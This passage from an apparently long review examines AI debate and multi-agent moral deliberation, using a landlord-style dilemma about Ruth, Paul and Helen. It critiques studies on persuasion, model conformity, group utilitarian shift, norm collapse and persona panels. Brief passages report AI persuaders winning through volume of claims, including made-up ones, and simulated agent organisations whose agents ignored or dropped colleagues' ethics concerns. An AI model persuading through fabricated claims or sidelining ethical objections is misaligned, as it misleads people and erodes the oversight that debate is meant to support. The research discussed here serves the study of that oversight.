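Irving and colleagues discuss a related problem that arises when a question depends on several lines of evidence. They suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Addition suits a utilitarian with reliable numbers, but it helps less when the debaters dispute whether a broken promise can be measured on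 the same scale as lost rent.

The judge can still test the final weighing by swapping Helen's and Paul's roles, so that Helen has confided in Ruth and Paul is about to sign the lease. If a debater would then reverse the verdict without naming a relevant difference, the original weighing was probably favouritism towards one of them. But a debater who ranks loyalty and money in the same order in both versions passes the test, whichever they rank higher.

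### Can two persuasive debaters cancel each other out?

A persuasive speaker has the most freedom on the last point in the table, because no document can contradict a claim about how much loyalty matters. AI systems are now very persuasive. In the June 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured, on a scale of 0 to 100, how far a text conversation shifted people's agreement with British policy positions. Such positions mix facts with values, as moral questions do.

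The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics and were paid to prepare. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, they shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models in the first three experiments included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much newer than those in the 2024 debate experiments.

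The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from the number of claims it makes. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Word limits, which Khan and colleagues already used, should therefore reduce the danger.

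The persuasive effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring for elections, but less so for debate as a training method, because the judge picks a winner immediately, before the effect can fade.

Defenders of debate can fairly reply that these people heard only one side. In the game, both debaters can be copies of the same model, so neither is more skilful. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger debater might get away with lies, so they recommended matched opponents. Khan's results support the defenders, since persuasive skill misled the judge when there was one adviser and helped the judge when there were two. Hackenburg's experiments do not test this reply, because nobody in them argued the other side.

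Liu's experiment doesn't refute the reply either. Both sides could speak, but only one used a trick. If both had, the tricks might have cancelled out. The experiment does show that a chance to answer is not enough by itself to undo the effect of a trick.

Even when two debaters are equally skilled, one can have an advantage because a particular judge will find some positions more persuasive. Suppose Ruth's judge once lost a close friend over a betrayed secret. Two highly skilled debaters will both notice this, but only the one arguing for silence can use it. Making both debaters more skilled doesn't remove that advantage, and may make the judge's history matter more.

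On factual questions, the truth is supposed to be easier to argue for than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations, true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when language models argued for them than when people did. It suggested that the advantage might shrink further as models become more persuasive. Khan found the opposite trend in debates, where each model faced an opponent and the judge could trust the quotations. A moral debate can also have an opponent, but it has nothing like a verified quotation to guide the judge's final weighing of the two sides.

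### From answer keys to moral verdicts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines *debate error* as the gap between the outcome of a debate and the true answer. The experiments with answer keys all measure something like this. Nobody can measure debate error for the lease, because there is no agreed answer.

The evidence applies to parts of a moral debate. Whether the lease lets Helen leave early is a question about a text that one side has read, like the questions in Khan's experiment, so an opponent who can quote the clause should help the judge. An opponent probably also helps by pointing out contradictions and people the other side has overlooked, though the experiments did not measure these separately. Since many moral disagreements rest on mistakes like these, debate could improve a good number of verdicts without resolving any dispute about values.

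The evidence that debate helps judges answer factual questions doesn't show that it helps them weigh values. When debaters helped Khan's judges, they did so by pointing to facts, but no passage in any document shows that a costly year outweighs a betrayed confidence. A high score on factual questions also wouldn't reveal that a judge who reads leases carefully thinks women should put up with more than men.

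Researchers can test for that kind of fault without knowing the right verdict. Irving and Askell suggest using an experiment in which employers received about 5,000 job applications with typically white or typically black names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but the name should not have mattered, so researchers can check whether a short debate reduces its influence. They can apply the same test to Ruth's case by swapping the sexes of Paul and Helen. They could also use cases on which almost everyone agrees, and see whether a skilful debater can persuade judges to favour keeping quiet about the blackouts. A method that failed these tests would be dangerous, but passing them would not settle the question of the lease.

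Judges could also say more about how they reached their verdicts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for a probability instead of a verdict, so that a judge who was only confused by the debate could stay near 50%. The judge of a moral debate could also name the point that decided the verdict. If it was a fact, such as the clause in the lease, there is decent evidence that debate is good at bringing out such facts. If it was the importance of loyalty, another judge might read the same debate and choose the warning, and an answer key for science-fiction stories can't show which of them judged better.

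## What happens to moral verdicts when language models discuss them?

In group deliberation, several models read the same dilemma, exchange reasons and may revise their verdicts until they agree or run out of turns. No judge picks a winner. Developers already build research tools and commercial products in which models discuss questions with each other, and researchers are exploring similar systems for arbitration.

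If three models discuss Ruth's case and all advise her to warn Helen, their advice seems more trustworthy than one model's, but whether it is depends on why they agree.

### A thousand quarrels from Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took their dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was to blame. The five possible verdicts are that the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information to tell. They collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025, which were probably too recent for the models to have seen in training, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most.

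These dilemmas are much closer to Ruth's problem than runaway trolleys are. One obvious weakness is that only one party tells the story. And because the posts were the most disputed ones, the commenters' opinions can't be treated as the correct answers.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the posts. In the parallel protocol, two models answer at the same time, read each other's answers if they disagree, and answer again, for at most four rounds. In the sequential protocol, the second model reads the first one's verdict and explanation before giving its own. The models were instructed to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch merely to agree.

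The parallel discussions went like this, as percentages of all 1,000 dilemmas:

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Revised its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 discussions with Gemini. It was the most lenient model towards the writers, blaming only the other party in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two models. Because it rarely changed its mind, the final verdicts in its discussions mostly resembled its first verdicts.

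The sequential protocol gives a reason to doubt that GPT-4.1 stuck to its verdicts in the parallel discussions because it had better arguments. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. If its arguments had been better, GPT-4.1 should have stuck to its verdicts just as firmly after reading Claude's answer.

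When all three models took part, they agreed on almost every dilemma, but their verdicts also depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the discussions ended with a verdict that blamed only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe these patterns with two quantities. *Inertia* is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and *conformity* is its tendency to give verdicts that other models have already given. They estimated both with a multinomial logit model, which gives each possible verdict a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The score for verdict v is

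score(v) = θ + φ + α × own + γ₁ × earlier + γ₂ × current

- θ is the model's general preference for v, such as GPT-4.1's preference for blaming the other party.
- φ is how strongly this particular dilemma favours v, whichever model is answering.
- *own* is 1 if v was the model's verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia.
- *earlier* is the number of times other models gave v in earlier rounds, and γ₁ measures conformity to those verdicts.
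- *current* is the number of models that have already given v in the current round, and γ₂ measures conformity to them. In the parallel protocol it is always 0.

The probability of v is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all five verdicts. Adding α to a score therefore multiplies the odds of that verdict by e to the power α. The estimates are easiest to read as these multipliers:

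| Model | Own last verdict | Each matching verdict in an earlier round | Each matching verdict in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose Ruth says nothing, Helen signs the lease, and Ruth asks the forum whether she herself was to blame. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the only verdicts are "to blame" and "not to blame", and that GPT-4.1 is equally likely to give either before it reads any other answers.

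In a sequential discussion, Claude goes first and blames Ruth. This multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 blames her by 9.20. If those odds were even to begin with, the probability rises from 50% to 9.20 ÷ 10.20, or 90%.

Suppose that in a parallel discussion, GPT-4.1 clears Ruth in round 1 while Claude blames her. In round 2, inertia multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 clears her again by 8.31, and Claude's verdict divides them by 1.30. The resulting odds are 6.4 to 1, so GPT-4.1 has an 86% chance of clearing her and only a 14% chance of blaming her. Claude's opinion is the same in both discussions, but here GPT-4.1 reads it after giving its own first verdict rather than before.

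The inertia estimates probably include some of the models' strong leanings on particular dilemmas. The formula has a term for each model's general leaning and one for each dilemma, but none for a particular model's leaning on a particular dilemma. If GPT-4.1 leans strongly towards the verdict that Ruth did nothing wrong, it will repeat that verdict, and the formula will count the repetition as inertia. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried a version in which inertia and conformity could reinforce each other. It fitted the data better and made most of the estimates smaller, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

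Not every model conforms. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but its odds of giving a verdict roughly halved when another model gave that verdict in the same round. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, revised its verdicts more often than any of the others (45%) but failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of its discussions. It often changed its verdict without adopting its partner's.

The instructions also mattered. GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed to agree on 17.4% of dilemmas under the original instructions. Instructions to treat agreement as equal in importance to correctness lowered this to 7.3%, and instructions to focus on convincing the opponent raised it to 23.9%. Just telling Gemini that it was about to have a discussion may have changed its answers. It blamed only the other party in about 27% of the dilemmas when it answered alone, with somewhat different instructions, and in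 about 51% in the first round of the parallel discussions, before it had read anything from its partner.

### Do the models persuade each other?

A change in a model's verdict is more reassuring if its reasoning about the case has also changed. To look for this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy and honest communication. They measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of values in both divided by the number in either. The overlap rose by 30% to 60% when two models disagreed at first and later agreed, and by 6% to 17% when they never agreed.

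The shared values could be a result of the switch in verdict rather than its cause, so they may not be evidence of persuasion. A model that switches its verdict has to write a justification for the new one, and justifications for the same verdict tend to mention the same values. By the end of the successful discussions, the overlap was 0.42 to 0.45, no higher than the average for all rounds in which the models agreed (0.42 to 0.48).

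Each discussion ran only once, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one dilemma. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also note that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

### Groups that accept more harm

In the Reddit discussions, which way verdicts moved depended on which models took part. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) looked at discussions between copies of the same model and found that verdicts tended to move in one direction.

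In one experiment, six models judged dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to produce a better overall result. Working alone, each model wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In groups, two or three copies of a model discussed the case for six rounds, aiming to reach agreement, and then each copy rated the decision privately.

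Groups gave higher ratings than lone models in *personal* dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to his death to save five. The estimated shift was 0.59 in log-odds (standard error 0.05), which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a lone model rated such acts 5 or higher 30% of the time, a group would do so about 44% of the time. Pairs shifted by 0.71 and groups of three by 0.57, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

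Verdicts on *impersonal* dilemmas, where someone flips a switch instead of pushing a person, did not change significantly. A conference poster by Keshmirian and colleagues reports a shift of −0.02. Ruth's choice involves no physical harm, so these results give little reason to expect that discussion would make models more likely to tell her to break her promise.

One of the sample discussions resembles *Sophie's Choice*. An enemy doctor tells a parent to choose which of two children he will use in a fatal experiment, and he will take both if the parent refuses. Two copies of a model discuss whether it is acceptable to choose. Their ratings rise from 2 to 5 over the first four turns, reach 6 on the eighth, and stay there through the twelfth. In private, one copy gives a rating of 7.

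A high rating is defensible here, since losing one child is better than losing both, but the discussion behind it is less impressive. Each copy praises the other's points and adjusts its rating to match or go slightly higher, and neither makes a sustained case for refusing. The rating rises from 5 to 6 partly on the grounds that such a trauma may lead to personal growth.

The experiment also does not show how much of the shift comes from discussion. A lone model answered once, while a group wrote at length before its final ratings. Copies of one model talking to each other are similar to one model writing a long text, so a fairer comparison would give the lone model six rounds to reconsider its own answer.

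### The same shift in people

Groups of people are also more willing than individuals to accept harm to one person for the good of many. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, including that being with others reduces stress and that people who feel connected are more willing to make such choices together.

Keshmirian and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues that separated three reasons a group might approve of pushing the man: it cares more about the five lives, it cares less about the rule against killing, or it is less reluctant to act at all. Researchers can tell these apart by varying the dilemma. If pushing the man would prevent nothing worse than a bruise, someone moved by consequences will stop approving, but someone who cares less about the rule may not. The study found that in human groups, only sensitivity to consequences had increased.

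The cause of the shift in models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire. With all six models pooled, ratings rose significantly only for actions that had the best result and also respected the rule. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But GPT-4.1 shifted only when breaking a rule had the best result, while Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall results. The pooled result and the GPT-4.1 result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045 and p = 0.049), and with so many comparisons, they are weak evidence for any particular explanation.

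A second questionnaire distinguishes two parts of utilitarian thinking. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to hurt someone for a greater good, and *impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone, strangers included. The table shows how each model's answers changed when it answered in a group instead of alone. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Dilemma ratings | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
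|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +1.65 | +3.35 | (−0.27) |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.57, only in threes | +1.67 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 | +0.80 | +1.63 | −5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.68 | +1.43 | (−0.23) |
| Qwen3 | +1.23 | (−0.43) | (+0.12) |
| QwQ | +0.69 | +2.61 | −0.77 |

In the paper's table, five of the six models became more willing to cause harm, while none became significantly more impartial and three became less so. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which reports a significant rise in impartiality across all the models. The abstract of the published version by Keshmirian and colleagues also gives "enhanced impartiality" as one example of what is behind the shift. If the table is right, the shift is a poor sort of utilitarianism, because utilitarians justify harming one person to save five on the grounds that everyone counts equally, and most of these groups accepted the harm without becoming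 more committed to that principle.

The tone of the arguments also changed. A program that labels emotions in text classed 39% of the arguments from models working alone as disgust, compared with 19% of those from groups. This fits the idea that being in a group reduces negative feelings, but the program measures only wording. Participants in a discussion spend part of each turn complimenting each other, which would make their text sound calmer whatever they thought of the killing.

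The published abstract adds that some instructions and combinations of models strengthen the shift and others weaken it. A developer therefore can't assume that a group of models will share its members' moral leanings, or that every group will depart from them in the same way.

### Norm collapse

In Todorov, Müller and colleagues' *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, five different models discuss dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The four researchers, from the Bernoulli Institute in Groningen, warn of *norm collapse*, in which a discussion replaces a range of moderate preferences with a few crude rules. The paper appears on what seems to be an author's own website, with no sign of peer review, so its findings need more caution than the others here.

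Five models (Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model) voted privately on 1,000 dilemmas, then discussed each of those they disagreed on for up to five rounds. They ended up unanimous on 94.7% of the 1,000 dilemmas.

Todorov and colleagues measured how much each attribute of the potential victims affected the choice. For species, a score of 1 means the car always spares humans over animals, and 0 means species makes no difference. Before the discussions, the models' species scores ranged from 0.14 to 1.00, with an average close to that of the people surveyed. Afterwards, every model scored at least 0.95. Across nine attributes, the average distance between the models' scores and people's rose from 0.209 for the pooled first votes to 0.315 for the group decisions.

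The rise partly comes from averaging the models together. If one model gives too much weight to species and another too little, their average can match people's preferences even though neither model does. Measured individually, the five models' average distance from people rose from 0.277 before the discussions to 0.313 afterwards, a much smaller change. Most of it comes from Qwen, which started closest to people (0.111) and finished furthest away (0.320).

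Group decisions can also become extreme without any discussion. Suppose each of five models independently spares the humans in 80% of dilemmas. A majority vote would then spare them in 94%. Todorov and colleagues compared the group decisions with the pooled individual votes, but not with a majority vote, so their results don't show how much of the collapse came from discussion.

Discussion clearly affected the votes, however. With other factors held constant, the odds that a model changed its vote were about 27 times as high if it had started in the minority. Models also changed their votes more often when the arguments were longer.

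Moving further from people's preferences is also not always a moral loss. People in the survey preferred to spare those of higher social status, such as a doctor over a homeless person. The models at first shared this preference almost exactly, with an average score of 0.33, but after the discussions their scores were between 0.15 and 0.21. This counts as worse alignment on the measure used, although many people would think the models had improved. Todorov and colleagues therefore do not claim that the group decisions were morally worse.

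### Discussion or a vote?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite critics of multi-agent debate, including Choi, Zhu and Li, who argue in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that majority voting accounts for most of the accuracy that researchers had credited to debate.

The first part of the argument is that voting works well even without discussion. If five models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. A researcher who compares one model with five that talk and then vote may credit the discussion with a gain that came from the vote.

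The second is that discussion does not improve the models' answers on average unless something pushes them toward the right one. Choi and colleagues treat a discussion as a random process in which each model's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. As a simplified example, suppose three models have the right answer and two have the wrong one, and in each round every model adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. The expected number of right answers remains three. If this continues until everyone agrees, they will agree on the right answer three times out of five, whereas a majority vote before the discussion would have produced it every time.

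Discussion can work better when a right answer is easier to defend than a wrong one, as Irving and colleagues hoped would be the case in judged debate. The kind of task also seems to matter. Todorov and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kaesberg and colleagues in which voting tended to work better for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge questions, while overly long discussions could make answers less accurate.

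Only some of this carries over to moral questions. Voting helps only if there is a right answer that each model is more likely than not to find. That is plausible for whether Ruth should report Paul's blackouts. For the lease, a vote of three to two shows only which opinion is more common among those five models.

Researchers can test the claim that discussion leaves the average unchanged without knowing the right answers, so they can test it on contested dilemmas too. The results from Keshmirian and colleagues count against the claim, at least for personal dilemmas, because their groups shifted towards accepting harm more than random copying would produce. Discussing moral questions may therefore have an effect that a vote on the initial answers can't. But calling the change an improvement requires an independent reason to think the new verdicts are better.

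A vote at least preserves the disagreement. If Ruth learns that three models voted for the warning and two for silence, she knows her case is contested and can read both sets of reasons. If the same five models discuss the case until they agree, she may see only one set.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each model is right 70% of the time. If five models independently give the same answer, the odds that it is right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four of them repeat the first, the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. A reader who sees five matching verdicts can't tell from them whether the models answered independently.

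Language models are far from independent even when they never communicate. Developers train them on much of the same writing and adjust them in similar ways, so a prejudice common in that writing will probably turn up in several of them. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared people's and models' judgements of headlines chosen to bring out bias. It used a measure of shared error that is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they coincide as closely as possible. The average was 0.39 for groups of people and 0.86 for groups of models. Only a minority of the models showed a gender bias individually, but their combined answer was significantly biased. Headlines are not moral dilemmas, but models that share a bias about women in headlines may well share it when they compare a woman's interests with a man's.

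The other problem is that a model may yield to the one that spoke before it. If GPT-4.1 answers after Claude and agrees, its verdict adds little evidence, because GPT-4.1 tends to agree with whoever has just spoken. Claude showed almost no such tendency, so its agreement is better evidence when it answers second. A developer who knew only that the two models agreed would miss this difference.

A group can also lose a dissenting view without anybody changing their mind. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes simulated organisations of AI agents that had to balance business goals against ethics. Some agents that had not considered ethics ignored emails from those that raised concerns, or left them out of later conversations. An agent working alone almost always considered ethics in its proposal. The effect of working in an organisation depended on the model, the instructions and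 the organisation's structure, and some organisations did no worse than a single agent.

A developer can easily guard against some of this by recording each model's verdict and reasons before any discussion, and by running the discussion in more than one order. If all the models advised Ruth to warn Helen before the discussion, they can't have agreed because some gave way to others, although shared training might still explain their agreement. If two of them first favoured silence and then gave way, Ruth should read their original reasons.

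## Can a panel of assigned viewpoints improve moral deliberation?

Models that discuss a dilemma freely often agree because one of them abandons its position. A developer can try to preserve the disagreement by assigning each model a viewpoint to defend, such as a moral theory or the interests of someone with a lot to lose.

### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have suggested something similar for a single person who, like Ruth, may be unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) proposed that such a person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. He offered this as "a kind of metaphor". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it into a method and illustrates the problem with the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner.

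| Theory | Kira's confidence in it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs counts too, but not that of clams | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always forbidden | 20% | Clams or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most probable, she orders the pork pie, though she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither rule accounts for the stakes. If only human welfare counts, Kira loses just a little pleasure by ordering the curry, but if pigs count too, ordering the pie means a pig dies for her meal.

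She could instead score every dish under every theory, multiply each score by her confidence in the theory, and add up the results for each dish. But there is no accepted way to put a ban on pork and the suffering of a pig on the same scale. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could also determine everything she does, even if she thought it almost certainly false.

In the parliament, a theory that Kira finds 1% likely gets one delegate in a hundred, however high the stakes are under that theory. The delegates bargain before they vote. They believe each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord include this deception because it gives a majority a reason to bargain.

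Suppose Ruth is 60% confident in a theory that puts promises first and 40% confident in utilitarianism. Each group of delegates rates her options out of 10, on its own scale:

| Option | 60 delegates for promises | 40 utilitarian delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 10 | 0 |
| Warn Helen | 0 | 10 |
| Give Paul a day to tell Helen himself | 8 | 7 |

If the delegates expected the majority to win, the 60 would vote for silence and get 10 points. With the lottery, those 60 expect only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points without a deal, and the utilitarians expect 0.4 × 10 = 4. Both groups do better by voting for the compromise, and nobody has to compare points across the two scales. If Helen signs this afternoon, the compromise is no longer available and silence wins by 60 votes to 40.

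Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is doubtful, because seventy delegates prefer the clams to the curry, twenty have no reason to mind either, and the ten who object to the clams have only ten votes to trade. The method allows either answer because it does not specify how the delegates bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) apply bargaining theory to the problem in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

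Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that the parliament's choices can form a loop, as the majority's ranking of Ann, Beth and Carla did. They add that specifying the best parliament may be about as hard as working out the best form of government.

### Six personas and 32 ventilators

Language models can write the delegates' speeches, which otherwise have to be imagined. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built ADEPT, a system in which six copies of OpenAI's o3 debate a medical dilemma. Each copy plays a persona defined by a text file, which lists the persona's main principle, the questions it should ask, its criteria for deciding, its style of argument and its "forbidden moves". The Deontologist asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, and may not treat consequences as decisive. The Consequentialist asks which option has the best expected result, and may not appeal to rights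 unless respecting them has good consequences.

Describing each assigned viewpoint in detail is probably useful. *Ethics Training Agents*, a 2026 paper about software that joins students' ethics discussions, reports that simply telling a model to adopt a deontological perspective often produced vague answers. The paper therefore gave its deontologist a name, a philosophy degree course and a set of opinions.

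In Zohny's dilemma, an English health authority has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients to need one within three days. The personas make opening statements, reply to each other and then vote secretly for one of four rules. Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal arbiter for the second run.

| Rule | Votes in the first debate | Votes in the second debate |
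|---|---|---|
| Rank patients by prognosis, reassess them every 48 hours, and move ventilators away from those who get worse | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| Rank patients by prognosis, and draw lots if they tie for the last ventilator | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
| Rank patients by prognosis, and never move a ventilator to help someone else | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
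| Use the first rule, with an extra point for essential workers | None | None |

The lottery won 4–2 both times, but with different supporters. Zohny's abstract reports that the new members changed the final positions of all four personas who stayed, but in his tables only three of the four changed their votes. The nurse gave up the first rule after the legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports taking a ventilator from one patient solely to give it to another. The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to the rule against moving ventilators.

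The consequentialist's switch is the strangest. In the first debate, it calculated that the benefit of moving ventilators outweighed the psychological harm to staff by about six to one. In the second, it also counted lawsuits, lost public trust and staff resignations, and reached the opposite conclusion. These may be good reasons, but its figures had no visible source, and Zohny himself calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient".

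He presents the experiment as evidence that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome, but the evidence is weak because he ran each panel only once. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the nurse might have switched with the original panel too. Running each panel fifty times would show how often the nurse switches with each one. Liu, Song and colleagues provide better support for the general claim in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*. They staged debates over 131 dilemmas about relationships, varying six traits of the personas, including age, social class and ideology, and found that these traits affected both the opening positions and the outcomes.

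The lottery's two victories are not strong evidence for it either. The same model wrote every speech, and Zohny suspects that it may lean towards options that look fair or uncontroversial, whichever persona it plays. The debate also left unclear whether the lottery allows ventilators to be taken from patients already using them. Most of the lottery's supporters praised it for leaving patients on their ventilators, and Zohny's abstract describes it the same way, but the rule as he wrote it covers only rankings and ties. Only the third rule forbids moving a ventilator, so a hospital that adopted the lottery would still have to decide whether to allow it, which was the question that mattered most to the panel.

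ADEPT also lacks bargaining, the best feature of the moral parliament. The nurse proposed a trial period of five to seven days on a ventilator, and the disability-rights advocate proposed correcting the prognosis scores for bias. Either might have made a good compromise, but the ballot contained only the original four rules. Each persona also had one vote, with no assessment of how plausible its view was.

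Zohny's claims for ADEPT are mostly modest. In a summary for the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, he describes it as a laboratory for moral reasoning rather than an oracle. He thinks it could help students see theories applied and help hospital boards find objections to a policy before they adopt it. Because ADEPT records every speech and vote, a board can trace an objection to the persona that made it.

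### Telling the story before deciding

A panel's speeches are only as good as the reasoning behind them. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, noticed that models asked to "think step by step" about a dilemma often overlook most of the people involved, or commit to an answer without admitting that anything is uncertain. They wrote a prompt that makes a model tell the story in the first person, in five parts. Ruth's case might go like this:

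1. *Protagonist:* I am Ruth. I know that Paul plans to leave, and Helen doesn't.
2. *Stakeholders:* Helen could lose her savings, Paul his job, and the bakery's staff theirs.
3. *Consequences, at least two steps ahead:* If I warn Helen, she won't sign the lease. Paul will then realise who told her.
4. *Uncertainty:* Paul may change his mind, and Helen may find another manager.
5. *Commitment:* I will give Paul a day to tell her, for these reasons.

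They tried the prompt on 100 everyday dilemmas with GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Other language models counted the affected parties and the expressions of uncertainty. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Prompt | Names at most one affected party | States no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 15–31% | 50–72% |
| Five-part story | 0–1% | 1–24% |
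| Longer plain prompt | 0–3% | 0–14% |

The stories were generally five to seven times as long as the step-by-step answers, and a longer answer can mention more people and doubts. When Cooper and Velásquez adjusted for length statistically, the improvement shrank but remained for GPT and Grok, and disappeared for both Claude models.

The longer plain prompt, a more direct control, instructed the model to explore every relevant perspective and express uncertainty before committing, and allowed it about as much text as a long story. This removed most of both faults. On the Claude models, 0% and 4% of answers to this prompt stated no uncertainty, compared with 20–25% for the story prompt. Answers to the story prompt still named more parties in roughly 90 to 95% of comparisons on three of the four models, counting ties as half. The difference was small on Grok.

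It is unclear how much the storytelling contributes. Cooper and Velásquez removed one part of the prompt at a time and tested Claude Sonnet again. The model named fewer stakeholders without the instruction to list them, and expressed much less uncertainty without the instruction about uncertainty. Removing the protagonist or the final commitment had no clear effect on either measure. It is useful for a model to list stakeholders and doubts when asked, but it may not need a story to do so.

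The faults may also be disappearing. A day after the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano showed neither fault on 30 of the dilemmas, even with the ordinary step-by-step prompt. Cooper and Velásquez think its developer had probably updated it.

### From 6% to 95% agreement

Cooper and Velásquez then turned the prompt into a panel. Three agents speak for the person who must decide, the person most affected and a third party, and another model acts as moderator. The rounds are numbered from zero:

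- *Round 0.* Each agent tells the five-part story from its own position.
- *Round 1.* The agents reply to each other.
- *Round 2.* Each states a final position, and the moderator combines the three into a proposal.
- *Round 3.* Each agent accepts the proposal, rejects it or asks for changes.
- *Round 4.* The moderator writes a new proposal that addresses all the requested changes, and each agent votes yes or no.

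They reached this design in stages, using five dilemmas chosen to set the parties against each other.

| Design | All three agents agree |
|---|---|
| Debate, with a fixed list of actions to choose from | 6% |
| Debate, with freedom to propose other actions | 9% |
| Vote on the moderator's first proposal, with requests for changes | 0% |
| Yes-or-no vote on the moderator's revised proposal | 95% |

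The first and last designs set the agents different tasks, so the increase from 6% to 95% does not mean that they became much better at resolving disagreements. In the first, they had to settle on the same action by themselves, while in the last they only had to accept a text that already included nearly everything they had asked for. The 95% also leaves out 18 debates that produced no proposal to vote on. It represents 78 of the 82 debates that reached the final vote, and counting the other 18 as failures lowers it to 78%.

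A second test used 30 everyday dilemmas and two models. The agents agreed early in 22 of 60 debates and unanimously accepted the final proposal in 35 others. Together these make up 95% of the debates, although Cooper and Velásquez report 100% convergence.

A further experiment suggests that the five-part story does not produce the agreement. With the moderator and rounds unchanged, agents reached full agreement in 52% of debates on new dilemmas when given the story prompt and in 63% when told simply to think step by step, a difference that could be due to chance. The moderator and the form of the vote probably contribute more to agreement than the story does.

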